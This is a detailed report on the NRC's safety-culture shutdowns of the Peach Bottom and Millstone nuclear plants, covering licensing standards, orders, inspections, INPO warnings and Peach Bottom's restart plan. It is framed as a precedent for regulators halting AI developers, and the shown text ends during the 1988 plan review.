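# Reactor shutdowns over safety culture at Peach Bottom and Millstone as a precedent for halting AI developers

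## How the US regulator licenses, inspects and halts a reactor operator

Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Millstone in Connecticut are nuclear power stations that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, kept shut for long periods in the 1980s and 1990s because of how their owners ran them. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut Peach Bottom, where operators slept on duty and managers tolerated it. Millstone's three reactors stopped in 1995 and 1996 for refueling or equipment problems, and the NRC then barred the owner from restarting them until it met conditions that included no longer punishing employees who raised safety concerns. Millstone is a less clear case because it also had many equipment problems, but at both plants the NRC treated failings in the organization as a reason for the halt. A government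 that wanted to halt a developer of advanced AI over how the company is run would face much the same question of whether a regulator may stop an operator for organizational failings when its equipment works.

### The license and the test behind it

Anyone who wants to run a power reactor in the United States needs an operating license from the NRC, and the company that holds one is called the licensee. Before granting a license, the NRC must make the findings listed in *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. These include findings that construction matches the permit and that the applicant is technically qualified. Above all, the NRC needs "reasonable assurance" that the company can carry out the licensed activities "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and in line with the regulations.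 The rule sets no numerical threshold for this assurance, so the NRC must use its judgment. The activities it judges include the work of operators and managers as well as the performance of equipment. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, keeps the same wording in the eCFR.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can in effect apply its licensing test again to an operator whose plant is already running. Under its *§ 50.100 Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*, the NRC may suspend a license for false statements or broken rules. It may also suspend one if an inspection, a report or "other means" reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the license.

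"The Commission" can mean the whole Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or just the commissioners who head it, up to five people appointed by the President. A large staff works under them, led by an Executive Director for Operations. Both the commissioners and the staff can halt a plant. In July 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, the commissioners themselves suspended operation of the undamaged Unit 1. The NRC wrote that it "presently lacks the requisite reasonable assurance" of safe operation.

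The NRC can halt a reactor over a company's organization without a vote of the commissioners. At Peach Bottom, a staff official, Executive Director Victor Stello, found that the NRC lacked reasonable assurance about how the company would operate the plant. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes a passage from the order in which he also called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety." Stello may have needed that stronger finding, because the rules of the time let the Executive Director issue orders only in emergencies, according to a draft rule circulated with *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (Chilk, 1990). The NRC has since dropped that limit, and its rule now gives the power to the Commission, which can delegate it. At Millstone, Frank Miraglia, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, signed the order that set the condition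 about employees (NRC, *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, 1996). A regional administrator, who ranked lower still, loosened the Peach Bottom order (NRC, *Modification of Requirements of Order*, 1989).

### Orders, letters and the watch list

The NRC sent Philadelphia Electric an order that the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission recorded as an "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause," effective upon issuance. An order of this type required the company to stop at once and to explain in writing why the NRC should not suspend, modify or revoke its license. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can give an order immediate effect only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it or that the violation was willful. The licensee then has 20 days, unless the order sets another period, to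 admit or deny each charge under oath and to demand a hearing.

The licensee can contest everything at that hearing, but it must obey the order in the meantime, so a reactor ordered to shut down stays idle while the case is argued. In 1987 the rules had no provision for hearing such a challenge quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) proposed letting the licensee ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The agency adopted this change in the early 1990s.

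A licensee will find it hard to overturn an order's immediate effect, because the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) need only "adequate evidence" to support it. In 1990 the agency compared this standard to probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough reasonably trustworthy information to convince a cautious person. An affidavit from a knowledgeable official could be enough, even if that official had no first-hand knowledge, and the presiding officer was to draw inferences in the staff's favor. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) later clarified that the licensee must first present evidence against the order, and the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports it. Under the current rule, the presiding officer may not pause the order while deciding, and even if the decision goes against the staff,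 the order stays in effect until the Commission itself acts. In 1990 the NRC argued that public safety outweighs the private interest and that a fast decision protects the licensee.

All of this helps a regulator whose case is about people, because evidence about an organization tends to be testimony and a pattern of incidents, rarely a measurement. Proving such a case in full might take months, but gathering adequate evidence takes much less time.

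In a confirmatory order, the NRC turns a licensee's promise into a legal duty. By consenting in writing, the licensee gives up its right to a hearing and to court review on the matters it agreed to, and the order binds it as firmly as one issued after a full hearing. According to the draft rule of 1990, other people harmed by the order could still ask for a hearing. The NRC has often used these orders for equipment, including in two orders to Peach Bottom that did not halt operations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmatory Order* to Peach Bottom Unit 3 followed from an event in June 1980 at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, where operators shutting down a reactor needed three attempts over about 14 minutes to get all the control rods in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Order to Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Confirms Agreement* (1998) announced the other, which required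 the owner to finish work on fire barriers before October 1999.

Millstone received both kinds of order in 1996. In August, a confirmatory order required the owner to hire outsiders to verify that it had corrected its design problems. The October order on employees was an ordinary one. Its terms applied "prior to restart of any Millstone units," the owner had 20 days to contest them, and they would become final if nobody asked for a hearing. All three reactors were already shut down, so the NRC had little need to make an order take effect immediately. Forbidding a restart has the practical advantage that the regulator doesn't have to show an emergency.

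The 50.54(f) letter is named after a paragraph of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*. Under that paragraph, every reactor license requires the licensee to submit sworn statements, on request, to help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* says the oath is meant to make the signer more aware of the legal duty to tell the truth. A licensee has no right to a hearing over such a letter, because it only demands information. The licensee's main protection is that the NRC must first justify the burden of answering, unless it is checking compliance with rules that already bind the plant.

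A 50.54(f) letter does not formally order a reactor to stop, but it can hold up a restart. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes how the NRC sent such letters to Millstone's owner between December 1995 and April 1996, requiring it to report, before restarting each reactor, what it had done to correct the problems there. Restarting without answering would have breached a condition of the owner's license.

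The watch list was the NRC's list of troubled plants. Category 1 plants had improved enough to come off the list. Category 2 plants could run, but had weaknesses that called for extra NRC attention until they had performed better for a while. A Category 3 plant had to stay shut until the licensee showed that it had set up and was carrying out programs that would bring substantial improvement, and it could restart only with the Commission's authorization. Millstone went into Category 2 in January 1996 and Category 3 that June. The listing was not an order under § 2.202, so it did not carry that rule's hearing rights. This was perhaps the most awkward position for a company with an idle reactor, because it needed the commissioners' approval but had no formal charge to contest.

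### How the NRC learned what went on inside a plant

The regulator can use these powers only if it knows what is happening at a plant. From the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed resident inspectors at the plants, where they could watch the control room, read logs and talk to staff. Inspectors can check the traces equipment leaves the next morning, but operators' conduct is harder to catch. An inspector saw a Peach Bottom operator apparently asleep in June 1985. The NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) reported that the later sleeping occurred mainly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift, over at least five months. The NRC acted on it only after information reached its regional office.

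The inspectors' findings fed into the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP, a periodic report in which the NRC graded areas of a plant's work such as operations and maintenance. (The NRC later replaced both SALP and the watch list.) The agency also regularly used these reports to comment on management. In June 1986, nine months before the shutdown, a SALP report criticized Peach Bottom's managers for poor communication between departments and a complacent attitude to procedures, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). A bad SALP report was a warning that the licensee could ignore until the NRC used one of the instruments above.

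Employees were the NRC's other main source of information. The NRC calls a safety complaint it receives an allegation, and at Millstone it received an average of 42 a year. An NRC review group took this as a sign that the company's internal channels were failing, since workers who get an answer from their own managers have less reason to go to the government. That seems right for Millstone, where other evidence supported it, but the number of allegations is an ambiguous measure in general. A plant may have few allegations because its workers are satisfied or because they are afraid to complain, and in its October 1996 order the NRC noted signs that some Millstone employees had been reluctant to identify problems at all.

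The industry also inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to each plant and gives it a rating. It keeps the ratings confidential, on the theory that companies will be more candid if the findings aren't published. The teams know from experience how a good plant runs, and they can raise leadership problems that don't break any rule. But INPO can't suspend a license, and the public couldn't see its warnings.

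### Safety culture as a ground for a halt

By the time of the Peach Bottom order, there was a new term, "safety culture", for describing this sort of trouble. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on that year's Chernobyl disaster. The term spread before anyone had defined it precisely. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and get safety issues the attention they deserve. More plainly, safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. In 1992 the group revised its account of Chernobyl and moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It still listed poor safety culture as a cause,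 and now faulted the designers and the Soviet regulator for it as well.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff soon adopted the term. When they reviewed Philadelphia Electric's restart plans, they looked for a climate that would nurture "the safety culture that must exist" at an operating plant. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported the staff's description of a lax "culture" in which people ignored problems or failed to notice them. No regulation required a licensee to have a good safety culture, so the NRC could act against a license over a poor one only if it lacked reasonable assurance of safe operation or the licensee had broken a more specific rule.

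It is harder to tell when a safety culture problem has been fixed than when a hardware fault has. In February 1996 Millstone's owner shut Unit 2 because debris could have plugged valves in the high-pressure safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. Engineers can identify what is wrong with such a valve, alter it and test it, and if it passes, the reason for the shutdown is gone. At Peach Bottom the NRC found that supervisors and plant managers either knew operators were sleeping on duty and condoned it, or should have known. Replacing those operators would have left the same managers in place, and no test can show whether a manager will act on the next bad report. The regulator has to judge from interviews, surveys and observed behavior, all of which people can improve while they are being watched.

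The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a good deal of discretion. Its *General Statement of Policy and Procedures for NRC Enforcement Actions* (1995) set out a general approach to penalties, but the agency could depart from it in a particular case. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, that looked at Peach Bottom, judged the NRC's actions reasonable but concluded that the agency needed criteria for deciding when to let a plant run again.

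## The sleeping operators and the order to shut Peach Bottom, 1984 to March 1987

Philadelphia Electric had more than two years of warnings about how it ran Peach Bottom before the NRC shut the plant. Zack Pate, INPO's president, listed many of them in a letter to a committee of the company's board on January 11, 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month. Pate wrote it after the shutdown and had some interest in showing that INPO had done its job. But he attached papers that INPO had given the company at the time, which contain much the same complaints.

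### Warnings to the company

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. In notes for their closing meeting with executives, they described "a pervasive unwillingness by managers and supervisors to confront, correct, counsel" or otherwise enforce standards. Plant managers believed their superiors might overturn any strong action, so they were reluctant to hold people to account. In 1985 INPO also told senior managers that the company's situation with its in-house employees' association was worse than at any US utility with a national union. These complaints were about supervision in general, but a supervisor who expects headquarters to overrule him has little reason to discipline an operator for sleeping.

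In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a Unit 3 operator sitting at the reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. Thomas Murley, director of the NRC's reactor office, told Maryland's members of Congress in a 1988 briefing that the operator denied being asleep and said he had been enticing the inspector to think he was. The NRC met with the company and the operator eleven days after the sighting. It took no enforcement action and asked the company to describe how it would prevent a repeat, according to *Enforcement History*, a list of the plant's violations and penalties by the head of the responsible NRC branch (Gallo, 1987).

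INPO returned ahead of schedule in December 1985 because it was worried. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the station were "unacceptably low," and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. At the closing meeting in January, the executives were so defensive that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it.

Two months later, on March 18, 1986, operators starting up Unit 3 pulled the wrong control rod out of the core. Control rods limit the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and operators withdraw them in a set sequence. According to the NRC's *Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1986), licensed staff also failed to check properly that they were following the sequence and improperly bypassed a system that enforces it. Four licensed people made errors, which is more worrying than one person's slip because the people who should have caught the mistake made mistakes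 too. Pate met privately with Everett and Austin in April and complained that the company hadn't trained its operators on similar events at other plants. The NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty in June and imposed it in December.

The SALP report came out in June 1986, in the same week as the proposed penalty. In it, the NRC criticized communication and complacency, doubted whether "those who have responsibility are being held accountable," and remarked on management's "defensive attitude." INPO had been telling the company much the same since 1984. Stello, the NRC's Executive Director, wrote to Everett about the report within days and met with the company's senior managers on August 1. In early November, he and the NRC's chairman met privately with Everett in Atlanta.

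By then Peach Bottom seemed to be improving a little. INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and improved its rating from 5 to 4, although it still blamed many plant events on inadequate guidance and supervision of operators. One vice president had been running both the company's nuclear and its fossil-fuel plants, but about three months before the shutdown the company gave Joseph Gallagher the sole job of overseeing nuclear operations, as Everett told the commissioners at the NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987).

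Operators had been sleeping on shift for at least five months before the order, so the practice had begun by about the end of October. INPO delivered its improved rating on November 12. Its experienced evaluators had just visited the plant and concluded, correctly or not, that parts of it were improving, while the night shifts were sleeping in the control room or about to start. The rating covered much more than operators' alertness and may have been fair on the whole, but it was not evidence that the shifts were under control.

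The last warning before the tip came on February 9, 1987, when the NRC fined the company $50,000 for dismissing an employee engaged in "protected activities," a legal term that covers raising safety concerns. The NRC had taken up the dismissal with the company as early as May 1986.

That penalty brought the total for the six that Gallo listed from March 1983 onward to $485,000. The GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* gives the same total for 1970 to 1987, so the NRC apparently imposed all its fines on Peach Bottom within four years. The GAO also found that Peach Bottom scored in a lower range on the NRC's performance evaluations than 15 other plants.

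### The engineers who reported it

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors. The engineers had operating experience, and the company assigned them to the shifts to help make the operators more professional. The operators strongly resented them, and Pate thought this probably made the operators' behavior worse. Operators once kept one of the engineers out of the controls area. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's management what they were seeing and, when that didn't work, told the NRC.

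Pate doesn't say in his letter which managers the engineers told, or when. Gallagher wrote on March 27, 1987 that someone had made the allegation to him only the day before, without names or times. If that was the first he had heard of it, the engineers' complaint had stopped somewhere below him. This would fit Pate's view that people at the company often didn't report problems to their superiors, and that managers often handled badly the problems they did hear about.

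It also matters that the engineers were contractors, with a different employer and presumably less to fear from Peach Bottom's managers. The NRC had penalized the company for a dismissal only weeks earlier, and an employee who knew about that might well have kept quiet, though it is hard to tell whether anyone did so for that reason.

The full extent of the misconduct came out only after the shutdown. In April 1987 an NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. In May the company told INPO that people had accused essentially every control room operator of sleeping or inattention at some point in the preceding months.

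The company's own investigators interviewed operators, clerks, cleaners and the General Electric engineers, and an INPO manager read the results that December. One or more of the people they interviewed reported that:

- everyone in the control room had once been asleep
- one person had once been alone there with the reactors at power
- operators played video games and had rubber band fights
- operators treated procedures as guidelines

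These were allegations, and the company had written no analysis of which were true. Not all of them can have been part of the NRC's case in March, but they suggest that the case was, if anything, understated.

### Why inspectors had missed it

Murley told the Maryland delegation that the NRC kept three resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, compared with two at most two-reactor plants, and sent extra teams from its regional office. He didn't explain how the inspectors had failed to notice operators sleeping on duty for months.

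The sleeping probably went undetected partly because most of it happened on the night shift. An operator who hears someone come in can also wake up, or a colleague can wake him. One person told the company's investigators that operators without NRC licenses, who worked outside the control room, had locked themselves in a room with covered windows and slept there.

The NRC also missed a chance to act in June 1985, when it treated the operator at the Unit 3 panel as an individual case and left the remedy to the company. That would have been sensible at a plant with strong supervision, but six months earlier INPO had told executives that Peach Bottom's supervisors avoided correcting people.

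In May 1987, the company's lawyer passed on a claim that an operator had twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector. Jay Gutierrez, the NRC's regional lawyer, recorded the call in *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. The NRC's internal investigators, the Office of Inspector and Auditor, investigated. The operator said that during the night of March 29 to 30 he saw the inspector's eyes close and his chin drop to his chest, and started talking to keep him awake. The inspector admitted that his eyes had become "droopy" around 5 a.m. but insisted that he hadn't slept. He had left the control room to revive himself, as his instructions required, while a second inspector stayed. The investigators concluded that the evidence didn't substantiate the claim.

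They also looked at a complaint that inspectors had distracted operators by socializing with them, but found too little detail to pursue it. Neither inquiry explains what happened in the months before the tip, because the inspector who struggled to stay awake was part of a special watch that began after it. The episode does show how closely operators could observe an inspector sitting among them, and they could also see inspectors coming to check whether they were asleep.

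### From the tip to the order

The NRC's Region I office, outside Philadelphia, received the information about sleeping operators on Tuesday, March 24, 1987. Gallo wrote instructions for a special watch that day, and on March 25 inspectors began covering the control room almost around the clock. The region assigned two inspectors to each evening and night shift so that one could relieve the other.

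Meanwhile the NRC's Office of Investigations began checking the allegations. Before the order went out, the office had confirmed that operators had at times slept, read unrelated material, played video games and left the control room area unattended, Stello told the commissioners the following year in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, he credited the quick response to cooperation between the investigators and the regional office.

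On March 27, three days after the tip, Gallagher sent the plant's managers a memo headed "Sleeping on the Job." Supervisors were to relieve anyone who appeared to be asleep in the control room and send him to the plant manager, who would suspend him at once and recommend dismissal. Gallagher allowed no exceptions. The policy relied on shift supervisors to enforce it, but within days the NRC found that some of them had been asleep or inattentive themselves.

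Stello issued the order on March 31. Unit 2 was already down for refueling, so in practice the order stopped Unit 3, which the company had to bring to cold shutdown within 36 hours.

### The order's reasoning

The NRC published the order in the Federal Register on April 8 (volume 52, page 11386). Stello based his argument about what the NRC could expect of the company on what people had done in the control room.

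*Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which the NRC sent to other plants, repeated the order's finding that one or more of the control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties on various shifts, particularly the night shift. The NRC said these staff included shift supervisors.

The next findings were that managers at every level of the plant either knew about the conduct and condoned it or should have known about it and acted.

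Stello then listed earlier cases of inattention or failure to follow procedures at the plant, several of which had led to penalties. The list included the June 1985 operator, the SALP report, the $200,000 penalty, and penalties from 1983 and 1984. He called the plant's enforcement history "poor," as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted that August. The NRC's summary of this part of the order in its restart evaluation does not mention the February 1987 penalty over the dismissed employee. Retaliation, which was central at Millstone, seems to have played no part in the Peach Bottom case.

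Stello also said that the NRC expects operators to give the plant their full attention at all times, and that sleeping in the control room shows "a total disregard for performing licensed duties." The company's chain of command and its quality assurance staff, a separate group that checks whether a plant follows its own rules, should both have caught the problem but failed to.

In a passage that Lochbaum quotes, Stello concluded from all this that Philadelphia Electric knew or should have known that its operators couldn't or wouldn't follow the NRC's rules, and that the company "has been unable to implement effective corrective action." He wrote that the NRC therefore lacked reasonable assurance that the plant would operate safely. He couldn't find such assurance until other relevant information emerged, so he considered continued operation an immediate threat to the public.

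The order had three main requirements, according to the NRC's 1989 summary. The company had to shut Unit 3 and keep both reactors cold, describe how it would comply with the rules while they were shut down, and produce a comprehensive plan for operating safely before it proposed to restart either one.

### How well the reasoning holds up

Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant, so the NRC depends on the company to supervise its own staff. If managers knew that operators were sleeping and did nothing, the NRC could expect the sleeping to continue. Had supervisors regularly caught and disciplined sleepers, the NRC would still have had a case against the operators it found asleep, and perhaps for a fine, but much less reason to think that the sleeping would go on.

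Managers who tolerate operators sleeping at the controls of a reactor are likely to tolerate other lapses, which the NRC may not have heard about. The sleeping alone would not show this, since a tired operator may be careful about everything else. Stello didn't state this inference in the passages quoted above.

The phrase "knew or should have known" leaves open whether managers were aware of the sleeping. That would matter a great deal in a case against one manager, but it made little difference to the company's license. A manager who knew had tolerated the sleeping, and one who didn't had failed to notice months of it, so neither could assure the NRC that it would stop. Stello could therefore act within a week, without first establishing who had known what. A later NRC chart, filed with Gutierrez's memo, suggests that managers did know. It lists among plant management's failures that managers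 did not act aggressively against inattentiveness when they were aware of it, and did not report it to senior management or the NRC.

The claim about failed corrections is more open to challenge. Stello grouped one apparently sleeping operator with errors involving the wrong control rods and other operating errors, all as inattention or failure to follow procedures. A company lawyer could have replied that these were different problems, and that the NRC had taken no enforcement action over the only earlier case of apparent sleeping. The lawyer could also have said that the company had just changed its senior nuclear management and had put the General Electric engineers on shift to improve the operators' conduct.

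On balance, the record supports Stello. The NRC had specifically asked the company in 1985 to prevent another such incident, and what followed was far worse. INPO had separately reached a similar diagnosis. The General Electric engineers did find the problem, but management failed to act on their reports, so they are weak evidence for the company. Austin conceded the main point in January 1988, when he wrote that the company's actions "obviously did not correct the root causes" of the operators' behavior.

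Stello's argument is weakest in its last step, where he moves from a lack of assurance to an immediate threat. His concluding passage does not describe how an accident might happen or how likely one was. The NRC had let Unit 3 run for a week after the tip, with its own inspectors in the control room. If the danger was that nobody would be awake to respond to an emergency, the inspectors' presence had presumably reduced it a good deal by March 31.

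The NRC used some of the week to check whether the allegations were true. Inspectors can't operate a reactor, and if the NRC has to sit beside the operators every night, it can hardly claim to trust the company that employs them. These are decent reasons not to let the plant keep running under that management, but they don't show that the danger was more urgent on March 31 than on March 25. The emergency requirement on Stello's orders may explain why he called the danger immediate.

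The lack of assurance was the stronger ground, and it would have been enough for a regulator whose rules didn't require an emergency. Under the licensing test, the regulator must be confident that a company will operate safely, so serious doubt about the company is enough to fail it. The NRC didn't have to find anything wrong with the reactor, and the company agreed that little was wrong with it. Everett told the plant's staff on April 3 that the problem was the attitude of some people there, not the condition of the plant or technical expertise.

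### Whether it was the only shutdown order

The NRC had ordered reactors to shut down before Peach Bottom. In March 1979 it ordered five shut because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The commissioners' suspension of Three Mile Island's Unit 1 that July is arguably another example, though that reactor was already idle. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, is therefore wrong to call the Peach Bottom order the "first and only" time that the NRC ordered a nuclear plant to shut down.

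Peach Bottom seems to have been the first case in which the NRC ordered a running reactor to shut down mainly because of how its operators and managers behaved. In the 1979 piping cases, owners could redo the calculations and strengthen any supports that were too weak. Philadelphia Electric instead had to work out for itself what would persuade the NRC that its managers had changed.

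## What Peach Bottom had to change before restart, 1987 to 1989

Stello had told Philadelphia Electric to produce a comprehensive plan for running Peach Bottom safely, but left its contents to the company. The company wrote one in four months, and the NRC stopped reviewing it two months later. Philadelphia Electric completed a second version in February 1988 and revised it that April, after its chairman and its president had left. The NRC's commissioners voted to let the plant run a year after that revision.

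### The plan that blamed the plant

The company submitted its "Commitment to Excellence Action Plan" on August 7, 1987, and its executives presented it to the commissioners at the NRC's September briefing. Austin said the plan contained almost 300 tasks and would probably take about 4,000 man-months over several years. He expected to finish the tasks needed for restart by mid-November. Twelve of the 36 people in the direct line of operations at the time of the shutdown, from the plant manager down to the reactor operators, would not return to their jobs.

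Austin also told the commissioners that the deficiencies were "site specific" and came from the plant's age and history. Of the four root causes listed in the plan, only the last concerned corporate management, which it said had been slow to see how bad things were getting. The other three were poor leadership by the plant's managers, late training of replacement operators, and a station culture that dated from before Three Mile Island. Everett pointed out that Limerick, the company's other nuclear station, had received very high marks throughout its history.

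Austin said that an outside consultant, Management Analysis Company, had confirmed the diagnosis. But in the letter to the board that Austin later forwarded, Pate wrote that the consultant's president had called him three days before the briefing and told him the problems were rooted in the corporate organization. The caller said he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier. Pate added that he wasn't accusing anyone of dishonesty, but he took the episode as another sign that the executives couldn't, or wouldn't, face problems in their own part of the company.

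On October 8, after sending the company two rounds of questions, the NRC staff put off further review until the company revised the plan. The NRC's restart evaluation gives two of their reasons. The company had not dealt with its past inability to find its own problems and correct them in time, and it had not shown how the plan's tasks would remove the root causes it named.

The complaint that the company did not find its own problems was harder to answer. General Electric engineers had reported the sleeping, and INPO and the NRC had spent years listing other faults. If the company fixed only the problems outsiders had found, it would still need outsiders to find the next ones.

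### INPO's letter and the change of executives

Philadelphia Electric announced a reorganization on October 9, and on November 25 it sent the NRC the corporate half of a revised plan. After an evaluation in September, INPO had put Peach Bottom back in category 5, its lowest. When an INPO team reported the problems it had found on a visit to the corporate offices in late October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all this when the company had just reorganized.

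In the letter of January 11, 1988, Pate called the situation at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," but put overall responsibility on the corporate nuclear organization. He wrote that the executives had had ample warning and that the habit of playing down or ignoring problems came from the top. He expected little from the reorganization, because managers who had failed for years to hold anyone accountable still had most of the key jobs.

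Pate also answered the company's argument from Limerick. He wrote that in recent years every utility with older plants that had opened a new one had done well with it, and he thought this was because they sent their proven people there. If so, Limerick's good record reflected the quality of its staff far more than that of headquarters. Pate thought that if either plant was an anomaly, it was Limerick. His argument seems right, though it rests on INPO's own reading of how other plants had performed.

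By then the company had removed the plant manager, the shift superintendents and some others at Peach Bottom. Pate didn't object, but he noted that nobody in the corporate organization appeared to have been held accountable. He warned that the operators, and people at other plants around the country, would conclude that the company had made the operators scapegoats. He wanted the company to hire more than one senior outsider and to hold people accountable for what had happened.

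Pate asked the company to send copies to the plant's co-owners, its nuclear insurer, and the NRC's chairman. INPO had no power over the license, but it could make sure people with money at stake in Peach Bottom read its opinion.

In his cover letter to the NRC, Austin wrote that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues." Austin left soon afterward. Three Mile Island Alert dates his resignation to February 3, 1988, while the NRC says he and Everett retired in March, so he may have announced it in one month and left in the other. John Kemper, the senior vice president in charge of nuclear power, moved to Limerick to finish building its second reactor. Joseph Paquette became chairman, president and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill became executive vice president, a new post with only nuclear responsibilities.

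The order had not required anyone at headquarters to leave. The timing suggests that Pate's letter was a major reason for the departures, but the directors also had to consider an idle plant and a stalled plan.

### From an order to a checklist

Philadelphia Electric sent the NRC the other half of its second plan, on the plant itself, on February 12, 1988, and the new executives submitted a revision of the whole on April 8. To meet the complaint that its tasks were not tied to causes, the company had gone back to the order and divided it into nine "shutdown issues":

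1. Control room staff slept or were otherwise inattentive.
2. They were careless about details and procedures, and complacent in general.
3. Shift supervisors and superintendents knew of the inattention and condoned it, or should have known.
4. Plant managers above them knew or should have known, and did too little.
5. The quality assurance program failed to catch the problem.
6. The company knew or should have known that its operators wouldn't or couldn't follow the rules, and had been unable to correct them.
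7. Management did a poor job of passing on its goals and policies.
8. Departments communicated poorly with each other.
9. Management concentrated on compliance and neglected the root causes of problems.

The company traced these issues to four root causes, much the same as those in the August plan, and set objectives for each.

| Root cause | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Corporate management failed to recognize how severe the problems were becoming | Tighten corporate control of nuclear operations; get better at finding and solving problems; strengthen independent assessment |
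| Plant managers led poorly | Install a strong management team; create enough management posts to supervise every function |
| The company was late in training replacement operators | Build a reserve of licensed operators; give shift workers other career paths and time off shift |
| The station's culture had not adapted since Three Mile Island | State the values; train managers in them; train employees in them; bring policies into line with them |

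Under each objective the company listed corrective actions, and under each action the tasks needed to carry it out. Appendices showed how these were connected, so a reviewer could trace a charge in the order to a specific task.

The sixth issue was close to the center of Stello's case. The company attributed it partly to the corporate root cause, and one of its objectives in addressing that cause was to reorganize to increase control and accountability. It removed two layers of management from the reporting chain and put a corporate officer at the plant in the new post of Vice President-Peach Bottom. He had authority over all regular employees there except those who did independent assessments, and he met regularly with the executive vice president.

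Dickinson Smith, a retired rear admiral with 25 years in the Navy's nuclear program, got the new post. He had come to Peach Bottom as plant manager in May 1987. The NRC staff checked his experience against their guidance for managers and concluded that the post would link the site to senior management and make people more accountable.

Each step made the issue easier to check but took it further from the original worry, which was Stello's doubt that the company could get its operators to follow rules. By the end, a reviewer could confirm that an officer existed, had the right powers and was well qualified. The NRC staff understood this gap, and wrote that their approval covered the plan's adequacy and that they would use inspections to judge whether it was working.

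The NRC had no general criteria for restarting a plant. It required the company to find the causes and propose the remedies, and once the staff had accepted the plan, carrying it out became the main test for restart. The advantage was that the managers had to think through their own failure and couldn't simply obey instructions, but nobody outside the negotiation could say in advance what would be enough. When a speaker at a public meeting asked what the restart criteria were, the staff replied in writing and cited two sections of their own evaluation, which described the review process.

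### What the NRC judged in October 1988

A panel from the NRC's regional office and headquarters reviewed the plan. William Russell, the regional administrator, later called such panels effective but "resource intensive," according to NRC minutes from August 1989. The NRC approved the plan on October 19, 1988, according to its next SALP report. The staff found the company's response to all four root causes acceptable, but the evidence behind those findings varied a good deal.

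The staff looked mainly at structure when they reviewed corporate control. Before the shutdown, the departments that did engineering, maintenance and construction for the nuclear plants had also served the rest of the company. Now a single organization under McNeill handled nuclear work and nothing else. The staff concluded that this gave adequate assurance of management involvement "if effectively implemented," and attached the same condition to the company's new descriptions of who was responsible for what.

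According to the NRC's evaluation, the company had raised the number of management posts at the site from 23 to 54. Of the top 16 line managers, 7 came from outside the company, 6 from Limerick or the corporate offices, and only 3 from Peach Bottom. Each of the six shifts now had a shift manager with an engineering degree and a senior operator's license, who represented the plant manager during the shift. The company created this post because operators had become isolated from management, especially at night.

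Eleven of Peach Bottom's 25 reactor operators were licensed only for a reactor that was shut down or refueling. The staff concluded that there were enough operators to run one reactor, and that the second would have to wait until more of them had full licenses. The company also changed the direction in which shifts rotated, which operators said left them less tired. Fatigue doesn't excuse sleeping in the control room, but the plan was stronger because it didn't treat the sleeping purely as a matter of attitude.

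Culture was the hardest part to judge. The staff drew on management and organizational development research, sat in on training courses, and interviewed operators and shift managers. The main course for licensed operators lasted 27 days and covered self-knowledge, communication and conflict, but nothing technical. Smith had set up a way for employees to write to him, and in September 1987 he told the commissioners he was getting about 50 comments a week, a few of them about conditions that could affect safety.

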